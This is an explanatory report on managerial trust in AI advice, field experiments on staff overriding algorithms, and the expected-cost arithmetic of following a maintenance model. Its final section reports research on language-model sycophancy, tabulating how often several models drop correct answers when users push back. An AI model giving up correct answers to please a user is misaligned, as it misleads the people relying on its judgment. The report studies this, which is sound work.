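The trial measured intentions a few minutes after a video, and Merritt and colleagues leave open whether the effect carries over into actual decisions. The managers also had no AI advice to accept or reject. The result is indirectly relevant to the refurbishment dispute. A head of operations who thinks the model is meant to replace the maintenance crew may judge its forecasts more harshly for that reason, and an executive who hears the objection can't easily tell how much of it is about the machine.

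Social norms may also affect how much managers rely on AI. *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision Making* describes a vignette study of 172 managers in seven countries. Managers relied on AI more in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and little tolerance for breaking them, and government endorsement of AI increased reliance further in those cultures. With only seven countries and about 25 managers in each, it is hard to separate the effect of tightness from that of other differences between the countries, such as how common AI already is at work.

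### How managers compare with the public

These studies are too few and too different to average. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, gives a baseline from other kinds of participants. It includes neither Keding and Meissner's experiment nor Haesevoets and colleagues', so the comparison doesn't count the same evidence twice.

Coders rated each task on whether people would see AI as more capable than humans at it and whether it called for personal treatment. The meta-analysis compared preferences across the four combinations. The table shows how strongly people preferred AI to humans, in standard deviations, so a negative number means they preferred humans. The last column is the range in which about 80% of similar new studies should fall. These figures leave out eight extreme results.

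| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment needed? | Average preference | Range for 80% of new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Even in the most favorable combination, the preference for AI is mild. If one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time. The ranges are also wide enough that some studies of tasks that should favor AI will find a slight preference for people, so the two ratings are far from enough to predict how a particular group will react to a particular system.

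The finding also doesn't fully explain people's preferences. It shows that people prefer AI for tasks at which other people, the coders, think AI is better, but not why they think so or whether they are right. More surprisingly, people don't always prefer AI for analytical tasks. In a supplementary analysis, they preferred humans by an average of 0.20 standard deviations for tasks that called for logical reasoning and little personal treatment. A company therefore can't assume that staff will accept a model's failure forecasts just because predicting failures relies on data.

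An R&D investment evaluated by an AI probably belongs in the table's first row, where the public also prefers AI, so Keding and Meissner's executives don't look unusual. If the true effect were 0.27, the public's average for such tasks, a study of their size would produce a statistically significant result only about four times in ten, again assuming two equal groups. The executives may have been keener on AI than the public, or the study's result may have been partly due to chance.

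The refurbishment dispute is harder to classify. Forecasting failures from 20 years of data also sounds like a first-row task, but the head of operations argues that this machine is unlike the others and needs individual attention. That is close to what the coders meant by personal treatment, although they had people in mind, not equipment. An executive who accepts that argument may prefer the employee for the same reason that patients prefer a doctor who knows them.

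Two other results in the meta-analysis suggest that vignettes overstate managers' willingness to follow AI. The preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behavior, and stronger when different people judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. An executive in a real dispute has to act and sees both judgments at once, and each of those conditions should weaken the preference for AI. However, the meta-analysis draws on ordinary participants, so the effect on executives could be smaller.

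### Aversion, overreliance or both?

Managers show both reactions, sometimes to the same advice. In the technology experiment, delegators and skeptics received identical recommendations, but delegators wanted to reduce their personal risk and skeptics wanted to keep control.

Evidence that professionals are averse to algorithms comes mostly from decisions in their own work. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey by Fildes and Goodwin of 149 professional forecasters, in industries from cosmetics to banking, many of whom either didn't use algorithms or gave them too little weight. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, observe that practitioners often refrain from using algorithms that could outperform them. The national security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues discounted advice on forecasts from both an algorithm and a person. In each case, the experts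 were weighing the algorithm against their own judgment. The executives who favored AI in the investment vignette were comparing outside advisers and had no forecast of their own.

That difference predicts the reactions better than seniority does. Aversion is most likely in people whose judgment the AI would replace, particularly if they have seen it make mistakes, can't change its output or fear for their jobs, all of which is true of the head of operations. Overreliance is more likely in people who have no independent view, hear no objection and want to share the blame. An executive reading a one-page forecast is often in that position, but in the refurbishment dispute the executive has at least heard the head of operations object.

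The evidence is stronger for the first pattern than for the second. Researchers have both induced and reduced aversion in experiments with real payments, though the participants were not managers. The evidence for the second pattern comes from the Nvidia forecasts, which were real but involved no investment, and from vignettes with no wrong answer.

Researchers would need to count both how often executives reject correct AI advice and how often they follow wrong advice to find out which mistake is more common. Suppose an AI is right in seven disputes out of ten, and two executives each follow it in eight. The first rejects it in two of the three cases where it is wrong, making one mistake. The second rejects it twice when it is right and follows it all three times it is wrong, making five mistakes. The second executive shows both aversion and overreliance, but a survey or vignette that records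 only how often executives side with the AI would score them the same.

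## Who turns out to be right when experienced staff overrule an algorithm?

Records from working organizations include the algorithm's recommendation, what the staff did instead and often the result, so researchers can use them to answer questions that surveys can't. Most of the good studies come from retail, hiring and public services, where employees could override the algorithm. Overrides made results worse in the best-known cases but helped in others, including a large experiment published in 2025.

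### Why raw comparisons mislead

People tend to overrule an algorithm when a case looks unusual, and unusual cases may turn out badly whoever decides them. Suppose a factory follows a model's advice on 1,000 routine machines, and 10% of them break down within a year. The staff overrule the model on 100 odd-looking machines, and 30% of those break down. If half of the odd machines would have broken down under the model's advice, the staff prevented 20 breakdowns, even though the machines on which they overruled the model broke down at three times the rate of the routine ones.

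Staff choose which decisions to overrule, and this selection can make their judgment look better than it is. If they overrule the model only where almost any decision would work, they will have an excellent record, but it won't show that they decide better than the model. A fair comparison needs the result of the other decision in the same kind of case, and that result is often missing. An employer doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have performed, and nobody knows how dirty a restaurant kitchen is if inspectors don't visit it.

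Companies can most reliably find out whether the staff or the algorithm is right by ignoring the staff's overrides in a random share of cases. Few are willing to do this, but car parts retailers have done it on a large scale.

### Two experiments with car parts

These retailers use algorithms because no store can stock everything. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a retailer whose average store has room for about 25,000 of its nearly half a million different parts. A model picks the parts most likely to sell at each location, and a handful of managers can override it.

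*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a test at a retailer whose tool flagged parts for removal from particular stores. Merchants could overrule the tool and keep a part on the shelf. For each of 4,397 parts, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant in the other 85%.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profit on products in the growth stage of their life cycle but lowered it on mature and declining products. In most of the study's checks, removing a growth product from a store cost about four times as much as removing a mature product gained. But growth products were too rare to make the overrides profitable overall, making up perhaps 6–15% of the cases by a rough calculation from the published estimates. A merchant who has talked to the supplier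 may have information about a new part that its short sales history doesn't show, while an old part's sales record already contains most of the relevant information.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a US chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm for some products, while other products were fully automated. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average.

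Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix gives the details of the experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants changed the forecast for 72–82% of the products in the groups with a published rate, and the average change in those groups was 12–17%. The table compares forecast errors with and without the merchants. The errors are squared, then scaled to make the groups comparable.

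| Products | Number | Error, automation | Error, merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-margin half | 8,742 | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower-margin half | 8,734 | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| Growth stage | 521 | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 16,955 | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Large suppliers | 8,903 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Small suppliers | 8,573 | 3.12 | 3.04 |

Only the improvements for higher-margin and growth products are statistically significant. For other products, the merchants made little difference or may have done some harm.

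The appendix also works out when a change improves a forecast. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error and *η* the merchant's change. The variance of the new error is:

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

Every round of changes adds some noise of its own, var(*η*). The changes reduce the total only if they tend to run against the algorithm's errors, lowering the forecast when it is too high and raising it when it is too low, and do so strongly enough to outweigh that noise. The condition is cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½ var(*η*). In this experiment the merchants added a variance of 2,361, and the covariance was −2,065, so the net effect was:

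2,361 − 2 × 2,065 ≈ −1,768

The merchants evidently knew something that the algorithm didn't. By the same formula, a well-informed employee can still make forecasts worse. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants' corrections would still have been in the right direction on average, but they would have added more error through noise than they removed.

Most of the gains came from the products with the highest gross margin (units sold times the margin on each). The top tenth produced 66% of the net gain in profit, and the top fifth produced 97%. Much of this concentration arose because the top tenth also brought in 62% of gross margin. But the merchants significantly reduced profit in two of the lower tenths. If the chain had accepted their changes only for the top three tenths, the total gain would have been about 7% larger, although such a cutoff is easier to choose after seeing the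 results.

Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for higher-margin and lower-margin products about equally often (82% and 79%), but they improved profit only on the higher-margin ones. Kesavan and colleagues connect this with motivation. People may override more skillfully when more money depends on the decision. That is mildly encouraging for the head of operations, though even the most valuable car part involves far less money than a refurbishment.

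The two experiments' results may differ because of what the merchants were allowed to change. In the earlier one they overruled the final decision about a store, while in the later one they supplied a better estimate of demand and left the calculation to the algorithm. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) had proposed a similar division after the first experiment, with buyers choosing the products and the algorithm allocating them to stores. But the products and the algorithms' tasks also differed, so the comparison can't prove that this division of labor made the difference. In both experiments, people added most where the sales history was short.

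### When nobody sees the rejected option

Hiring managers have private information that merchants lack, because they meet the applicants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group, and could still hire anyone. The firms introduced the test location by location, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that testing lengthened the average stay in the job by about 15%.

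Hoffman and colleagues looked at how often managers hired lower-scoring applicants while higher-scoring ones were available. They compared managers with similar applicants to choose from, since a manager with no high-scoring applicants has to hire lower scorers. Managers who appeared to overrule the test more often than others hired people who left sooner.

An early version of the study included a more direct comparison, according to Carrier Management (2015). Managers sometimes hired a middle scorer first and a top scorer from the same pool for a later opening. Those top scorers stayed about 8% longer than the people chosen ahead of them, which is roughly an extra week given a median stay of about three months.

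This is a hard test for the algorithm. If the managers had noticed something wrong with the top scorers they passed over, those applicants should have been worse than the typical top scorer, yet they stayed longer than the managers' favorites. The comparison leaves out top scorers who were never hired, and they may have been the weakest of all. Length of stay is also only one measure of a good hire, and a manager might reasonably accept a shorter stay from a more productive worker.

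The missing results are a bigger problem in restaurant inspections. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot that gave a US city's inspectors recommendations about where to go. The figures here come from a 2022 draft of the same paper by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues.

Each inspector first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then added restaurants picked by two algorithms and shuffled the list. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other combined past violations with data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors were supposed to work down the list but could go where they liked, and they visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants assigned to them. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20. For restaurants that only one of the algorithms had ranked that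 high, the figures were 27% and 29%, depending on the algorithm.

Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points for violations, with serious violations earning more points. Those picked by either algorithm were dirtier, averaging about five points more, the score for one violation of the most serious kind. The simple average did about as well as the more elaborate model, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizable difference.

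The inspectors might have visited only the algorithms' most promising suggestions and skipped restaurants that they knew to be clean. In that case the visited ones would exaggerate the algorithms' advantage. A rough calculation shows how much skipping of this kind it would take to erase it. Inspectors visited about 28% of the algorithms' picks, which averaged 11.8 points. If *x* is the average for the unvisited 72%, and the inspectors' own picks averaged 6.8 whether or not anyone visited them, the two approaches are equally good when:

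0.28 × 11.8 + 0.72*x* = 6.8, so *x* ≈ 4.9

The unvisited restaurants would need to have had less than half the violations of the visited ones. That would require inspectors to be very good at telling the algorithms' good suggestions from their bad ones, and it would be odd for people with that skill to fill their own lists with cleaner restaurants. Glaeser and colleagues also found no sign that inspectors favored the algorithms' higher-ranked suggestions. They acknowledge, though, that nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were.

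Inspectors also had other things to consider, and afterward they most often cited distance to explain their choices. But an unvisited restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one they drove to next. They were not significantly better at catching overdue inspections, and they didn't concentrate on more serious violations or more popular restaurants. They favored older businesses, which averaged 7.3 years in operation, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks. Some inspectors believed that older restaurants had more violations, so they may have been following a rule of thumb that the data didn't support.

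Dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain much of this, because the city told inspectors only that its data team had used data to add restaurants. Inspectors can still know things that no algorithm takes into account. A manager in another city's department pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need a visit just before the season starts and they get busy.

### Following an old rule

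Employees may also overrule an algorithm because they are pursuing a different goal. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where one manager per country sets the discounts. Each week a tool forecast demand and recommended a revenue-maximizing price for each group of products. Managers could change any of these prices. The table gives their decisions in the 2010 winter sale.

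| Manager's decision | Countries where Zara owns the stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The tool's median recommendation was no further discount that week, while the managers' median choice was a cut of 19.9%. Before the tool, managers usually cut a price when the stock seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. But selling everything doesn't always bring in the most revenue. A store that sells 60 of its 100 coats at €50 takes in €3,000, while one that sells all 100 at €25 takes in €2,500. Managers were more likely to depart from the recommendation when stock was selling slowly, as you would expect if they were still following their old rule, even though their bonuses depended on revenue.

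Zara's records don't include a direct estimate of what the overrides cost, because the company never enforced the tool's prices in a random share of cases. The best support for the tool is a controlled pilot that Caro and Gallien ran in Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, which raised clearance revenue by 5.8% (*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, 2011). The pilot compared the new pricing process with the old one, so it is evidence that the tool was useful but doesn't show that every override was a mistake. A manager who knew about a local holiday, for example, could have been right to cut a price.

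Zara also changed its software to show each manager's revenue performance, with no clear effect. A year later it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the tool more often, by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the other countries. If all their overrides had rested on local knowledge, adding that figure shouldn't have reduced them so much. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so this estimate is less certain than one from a randomized trial.

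### Where overrides helped

The strongest evidence that employees can recognize an algorithm's mistakes comes from a child protection hotline, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined cases in which the tool displayed an incorrect estimate of the risk. Staff were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. This approach avoids much of the selection problem because the researchers knew which scores were wrong without inferring it from what happened later. However, the study did not measure how the children fared.

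*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarizes 39 papers in the journal Management Science, describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) on loan applications. People and an algorithm working together made better final decisions than either alone in all four versions of the process. The benefit was greater when people looked for inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and overrode it because of them. They had a specific reason to doubt the recommendation, which is a better basis for an override than a general distrust of models.

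In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that staff changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large. One possible reason is that staff find good news about future sales easy to believe and pleasant to report. The head of operations who keeps a worn machine for another year is also making an optimistic correction, though that decision has little else in common with a sales forecast.

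The size of the change may matter too. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies in which small changes to an algorithm's forecasts tended to reduce accuracy and larger ones tended to improve it. People probably make a large change when they know something definite, such as a customer canceling a contract, and a small one when they just feel like adjusting the number. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research in which only small departures from a recommendation helped, so size alone is a poor guide. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the freedom to make small changes made people more willing to use a model. If small changes do reduce accuracy, a company might have to accept slightly worse forecasts to get staff to use them.

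The reason for an override seems to be a better guide than its size to whether it will help. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarizes a study of a large retailer in which managers improved forecasts when there was little historical data or conditions were uncertain. They did harm when they gave in to pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there and found that the effects of managers' interventions varied widely and that some were harmful. An average loss like Kesavan and Kushwaha's 5.77% can therefore include many sound overrides.

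How good staff look also depends on the quality of the algorithm, and staff who improve on a crude one may add nothing to a good one. Columbia Business School describes research on a company that let local staff adjust centrally set prices. The researchers estimated that using the same information to set a separate, optimized price for each market could have earned the company up to 27% more profit than the staff's adjustments did.

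### From spare parts to a single expensive machine

There is little evidence from industry. The car parts experiments were about what to put on store shelves, and comparable trials in maintenance or process control are hard to find. The closest case in energy is a 2019 study of hydropower by Käki, Kemppainen and Liesiö, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list among studies where people departed from a model because it left out relevant costs or incentives. The researchers improved the model once they understood why people had overridden it, so the overrides were useful whether or not they were the right decisions at the time.

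An experiment at an aluminum retailer comes closest to industrial sales. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a model that learned to imitate each salesperson's past pricing. Showing salespeople the model's price raised profit on the affected quotes by 11%. The model had no knowledge that the salespeople lacked, but it applied their expertise more consistently than they did. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, the thesis behind this work, found that human judgment was still better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

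A disputed refurbishment is more like the uncommon product than the routine quote. It is also a single large decision, while nearly all of these algorithms made many small ones. A Zara manager had hundreds of prices to set each week and couldn't think hard about all of them. An executive with one $5 million decision can spend days on it, question the head of operations and pay for a second inspection. Some of the mistakes in these studies may come from haste or habit, and the extra time could reduce them.

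But the large numbers also made it possible to find out who was right. By the standard used earlier for the daily settings, it takes about 194 independent results to distinguish a 60% success rate from 50%. A company with five major disputes a year would need almost 39 years to test its head of operations this way, even if it could tell afterward who had been right each time. It could run a randomized trial on cheaper machines, but an engineer who is usually wrong about small pumps might still be right about the main turbine.

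Like the head of operations, the managers in the hiring study had in-person information that the algorithm lacked, and their exceptions still turned out worse. That doesn't make an inspection worthless, because a crack in a bearing is much more direct evidence about the bearing than an interview is about whether someone will quit in three months. The algorithms in these studies were mostly simple and worked from sales records, test scores or past violations, whereas a current model that can analyze photographs and inspection notes might also detect the crack. The head of operations would then have less private information than the merchants had.

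## When should a company follow the AI?

An executive's decision about a particular machine depends on how likely it is to fail, given what both the AI and the head of operations have reported, and on how the cost of a failure compares with the cost of preventive work. Records of past overrides can show who is usually right, but the better forecaster isn't always the one to follow in a particular case.

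### Refurbish or wait?

The figures in this example are fictional. Refurbishing the machine costs $2 million and prevents any failure in the coming year, while a failure would cost $10 million. If *p* is the chance of failure, waiting costs *p* × $10 million on average, so the work pays when:

*p* × 10 > 2, or *p* > 20%

Suppose that 10% of machines like this one fail within a year. The AI flags 80% of the machines that are going to fail, but also 10% of the sound ones. The head of operations inspects each machine and clears 90% of the sound ones to keep running, but also 40% of those that are going to fail. For 1,000 machines, the numbers work out as follows:

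| Machines | Will fail | Sound | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The AI flags them | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| The AI flags them, the head of operations clears them | 32 | 81 | 28% |
| The same, if inspections wrongly clear only 20% of failing machines | 16 | 81 | 16% |

The AI's warning raises the chance of failure from 10% to 47%, and the inspection lowers it to 28%. That is still above the 20% threshold, so the company should refurbish. Waiting would cost $2.8 million on average. With the more careful inspections in the last row, the chance falls to 16% and the company should wait. Waiting becomes the better choice once the head of operations wrongly clears fewer than about 25% of failing machines.

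Multiplying odds gives the same result:

odds of failure = (10 ÷ 90) × (80 ÷ 10) × (40 ÷ 90) ≈ 0.395

chance of failure = 0.395 ÷ 1.395 ≈ 28%

The AI's warning is eight times as common among failing machines as among sound ones, so it multiplies the odds of failure by eight. Its clearance is less than half as common among failing machines as among sound ones, so it cuts the odds of failure by more than half.

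In the 113 disputes in the third row, the head of operations is right about 81 machines (72%). The company should still follow the AI every time, because refurbishing all 113 machines costs $226 million, while waiting costs $320 million in failures. Most of the refurbishments will turn out to be unnecessary, so a company that considered only how often each side was right would choose the more expensive option.

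The answer depends heavily on how often the AI raises false alarms. If it flagged 20% of healthy machines instead of 10%, the chance of failure after both reports would be 16%, and waiting would be cheaper. Missed failures matter less here, since an AI that caught only 60% of failing machines would still leave the chance at 23%. An executive therefore needs to know the AI's false-alarm rate, which Siemens' Maintain-AI vignette does not give.

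The example also treats the whole $2 million as avoidable. The head of operations says only that the machine will last another year, and the company may have to refurbish it then anyway. If a refurbishment lasts five years, doing it a year early wastes about a fifth of its value, or $400,000. A failure would cost $8 million more than the planned work if the $10 million includes restoring the machine. The threshold then falls to 0.4 ÷ 8, or 5%, and the company should refurbish even after the more careful inspection.

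### When the AI and the employee make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the AI and the head of operations make errors independently. Among machines that are going to fail, the head of operations must be equally likely to clear those the AI flagged and those it didn't, and the same must hold among sound machines. This assumption may well be false if both rely on similar evidence. For example, a sound but noisy machine might trigger the vibration sensor and also worry the inspector.

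Overlapping errors can strengthen or weaken the case for refurbishing, even if each side's overall error rates stay the same. Suppose the head of operations clears only 45 of the 90 sound machines that the AI flagged, because their noise is alarming. If the head of operations also clears 28 of the 80 failing machines it flagged, then 28 of the 73 cleared machines will fail, or 38%, and the case for refurbishing is stronger. Suppose instead that the 20 failing machines the AI missed show no sign of trouble, so the head of operations clears all of them. The head of operations clears 40 failing machines in total, so the other 20 are among those the AI flagged. With 81 flagged sound machines also cleared, the chance that a flagged machine will fail after being cleared is 20 in 101, just low enough to wait.

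People tend to ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's. A study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and didn't account for the correlation between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this failure to account for correlation, known as correlation neglect, in its model of a person who imperfectly combines private information with an AI's recommendation.

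### What is another inspection worth?

The executive could also ask an outside engineer to inspect the machine. Suppose the engineer is as accurate as the head of operations and makes independent errors. The engineer would clear about 86 of the 113 disputed machines, and 13 of those would fail. That is a 15% chance of failure, so the company should wait. The other 27 machines would have a 70% chance of failure, so the company should refurbish them.

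The extra inspection cuts the average cost per disputed machine from $2 million to about $1.62 million, so it is worth doing if it costs less than about $380,000, including the cost of any delay. Even a perfect test would be worth only $1.43 million.

The first inspection had no value by itself because it couldn't change the decision. The company would refurbish a flagged machine whether or not the head of operations cleared it. The inspection became useful only because two clearances together can outweigh the warning. The second inspection is less independent, and so less useful, if the engineer doing it reports to the head of operations or reads the first report before looking at the machine.

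### Ten times the stakes

If the refurbishment costs $20 million and a failure costs $100 million, the threshold is still 20% for a risk-neutral company, which cares only about its average costs. Larger stakes don't make either side more believable, but they do make further investigation worthwhile, since the outside engineer's inspection is now worth up to $3.8 million.

A risk-averse company would pay extra to avoid a large loss. One common way to model this is to assume that the company tries to maximize the average logarithm of its net worth, *W*, so that each further dollar lost hurts more. The threshold becomes:

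threshold = ln(*W* ÷ (*W* − cost of work)) ÷ ln(*W* ÷ (*W* − cost of failure))

A company worth $150 million should refurbish if the chance of failure is above 19.5% with the original costs, or above 13.0% with costs ten times as large. If the chance of failure is 16%, it should wait at the original costs and refurbish at the larger ones. Caution is a reason to follow the AI here only because the AI recommends refurbishing, which is the safer option. If the AI recommended waiting and the head of operations recommended refurbishing, the same caution would be a reason to follow the head of operations.

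The risk of insolvency can raise or lower the threshold. Suppose a $100 million failure would bankrupt a company worth $50 million. The owners can lose only their $50 million, and creditors bear the rest. For the owners, a $20 million refurbishment pays only if the chance of failure is above 40%, so at 28% they would rather take the risk. A larger company might survive the failure but lose another $50 million through canceled contracts and emergency borrowing. Its threshold would be 20 ÷ 150, or about 13%.

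### The broken leg

Error rates are useful when an inspection resembles many earlier ones, but occasionally an employee knows a fact so unusual that past records are no guide. Meehl, who reviewed early studies comparing formulas with experts, gave the classic example. A formula correctly predicts from a man's habits that he is very likely to go to the movies tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

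A company has good reason to override the AI when an employee finds a specific fact that the AI did not account for. Suppose the AI warns that a factory machine is about to fail, and the head of operations finds that the vibration sensor is loose and has been rattling against its mount. The loose sensor explains the warning, and anyone can check it. An inspector's general impression that the machine will last another year is a competing forecast, and it deserves only as much weight as the inspector's track record supports.

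The danger is that experts see too many "broken legs", exceptional facts that justify overriding a statistical prediction. In his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies favored the expert's judgment over the statistical method. Either real broken legs were rare in those studies, or experts canceled out their gains from spotting them by acting on imaginary ones.

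Even people who have a valuable fact often use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving it much the same weight each time, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This habit, which the researchers call naive advice weighting, raised prediction error by 20–61%.

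Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 500 coats but has no data on a promotion that will add 100. An employee knows about the promotion but underestimates ordinary demand at 440, so predicts 540. Averaging the two predictions gives 520, while adding the promotion to the algorithm's figure gives 600. In a week without a promotion, averaging 500 and 440 gives 470, which is worse than using the algorithm's prediction alone. An employee who averages therefore follows the algorithm too closely when there is a promotion and not closely enough when there isn't.

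Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced participants' error by 25% by showing them which information the algorithm used. Teaching them to stop averaging their own judgment with the algorithm's, and to depart from it only when they had information it lacked, reduced error by 34%. A company could do something similar by listing the model's inputs beside each warning and asking the head of operations what is missing. A fixed rule, such as the split of 70% human and 30% machine that many managers found acceptable, would instead give the model the same weight in every decision, regardless of what information it lacked.

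### Will the employee still investigate?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) argues that the accuracy of the inspection should depend on who makes the final decision, because employees have less reason to investigate if the AI is going to decide anyway. The analysis so far hasn't included this effect.

In their model, a company and an employee have somewhat different preferences. The employee's favorite option gives the company a fraction α of what the company's own favorite would. The company's favorite gives the employee a fraction β of the benefit *b* they would get from their own. At first, nobody knows which option is which. The employee can find out with probability *e* by making an effort, and the AI finds out with probability *E*. The side with decision authority chooses its preferred option if it knows which one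 that is, and otherwise accepts the other side's recommendation.

The employee keeps working harder until the cost of a little more effort equals its expected benefit, which is:

(1 − *E*β) × *b* if the employee decides

(1 − *E*) × *b* if the AI decides

If the AI decides, the employee's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, whereas it always matters if the employee decides. An employee who decides can still fall back on the AI, but that fallback is worth β as much to them. Since β is at most 1, giving the AI authority can't increase effort and usually reduces it. Athey and colleagues describe the employee as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

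For example, suppose the company's favorite option is worth $1 million to it, α is 0.9, β is 0.5, and the AI finds out half the time. Let *b* be 1 and the cost of effort be *e*² ÷ 2, a form the paper also uses.

| Arrangement | Employee finds out | Average value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Employee decides | 75% | $800,000 |
| AI decides, and effort doesn't change | 75% | $837,500 |
| AI decides, and effort falls | 50% | $725,000 |

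A company that ignored the change in effort would give the AI authority, expecting to gain $37,500 per decision, but would lose $75,000 instead.

In the model, a more reliable AI can make the company worse off. The company in this example would earn $900,000 with no AI. The size of this effect isn't credible, partly because the cost formula implies that an employee without an AI always finds out. But a more reliable AI could still hurt the company if employees work much less hard when they have a fallback. Athey and colleagues show that a company might then deliberately use a less reliable AI, or one whose choices the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid those choices. If the AI is close to perfect, it should decide regardless of these effects.

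The same thing could happen in the refurbishment dispute. Suppose the head of operations at first wrongly clears 20% of failing machines, but the executive always sides with the AI. After a few years the inspections become careless and wrongly clear 40%. By the earlier calculation, overriding them is now the right decision, but only because the executive's habit made them worse. The careful inspections would have saved the company $200,000 for each machine the AI flagged, while the careless ones save nothing.

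The model doesn't help decide who is right about a particular machine. In its basic version, neither side is ever confidently wrong, so they disagree only because they want different things. Here, the head of operations may want to avoid stopping production, but the two sides also disagree about the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found in their study of radiologists that, unless people can learn to properly combine the AI's assessment with their own, it is best to assign most cases either to the AI or to a person, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

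### Can a language model hold its position?

The repair calculation is valid only if the AI's error rates stay the same when somebody argues with it. A forecasting model that uses sensor data gives the same forecast no matter who objects, but a language model may change its answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when the model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four language models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, without providing any new information.

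| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 71% of its right answers after the blunt contradiction but was fairly steady after the polite question. GPT-5.2 was less steady after the polite question, losing 54% of its right answers, while Gemini 3 Pro was steady after both. Newer models have since replaced these three, whose results differed too much to predict whether any particular successor is steady.

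An objection can also lead a model to correct a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, works out when objecting helps overall. If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Objecting to a model's answers raises its accuracy when its starting accuracy, *a*, is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. In one of Lee's tests, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, started at 66% accuracy, corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones. The break-even point was 76%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, or word fragments, the same model corrected only 12% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. The rule gives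 GPT-5.2 a break-even point of 14% after "Are you sure?", far below its accuracy of 66.5%.

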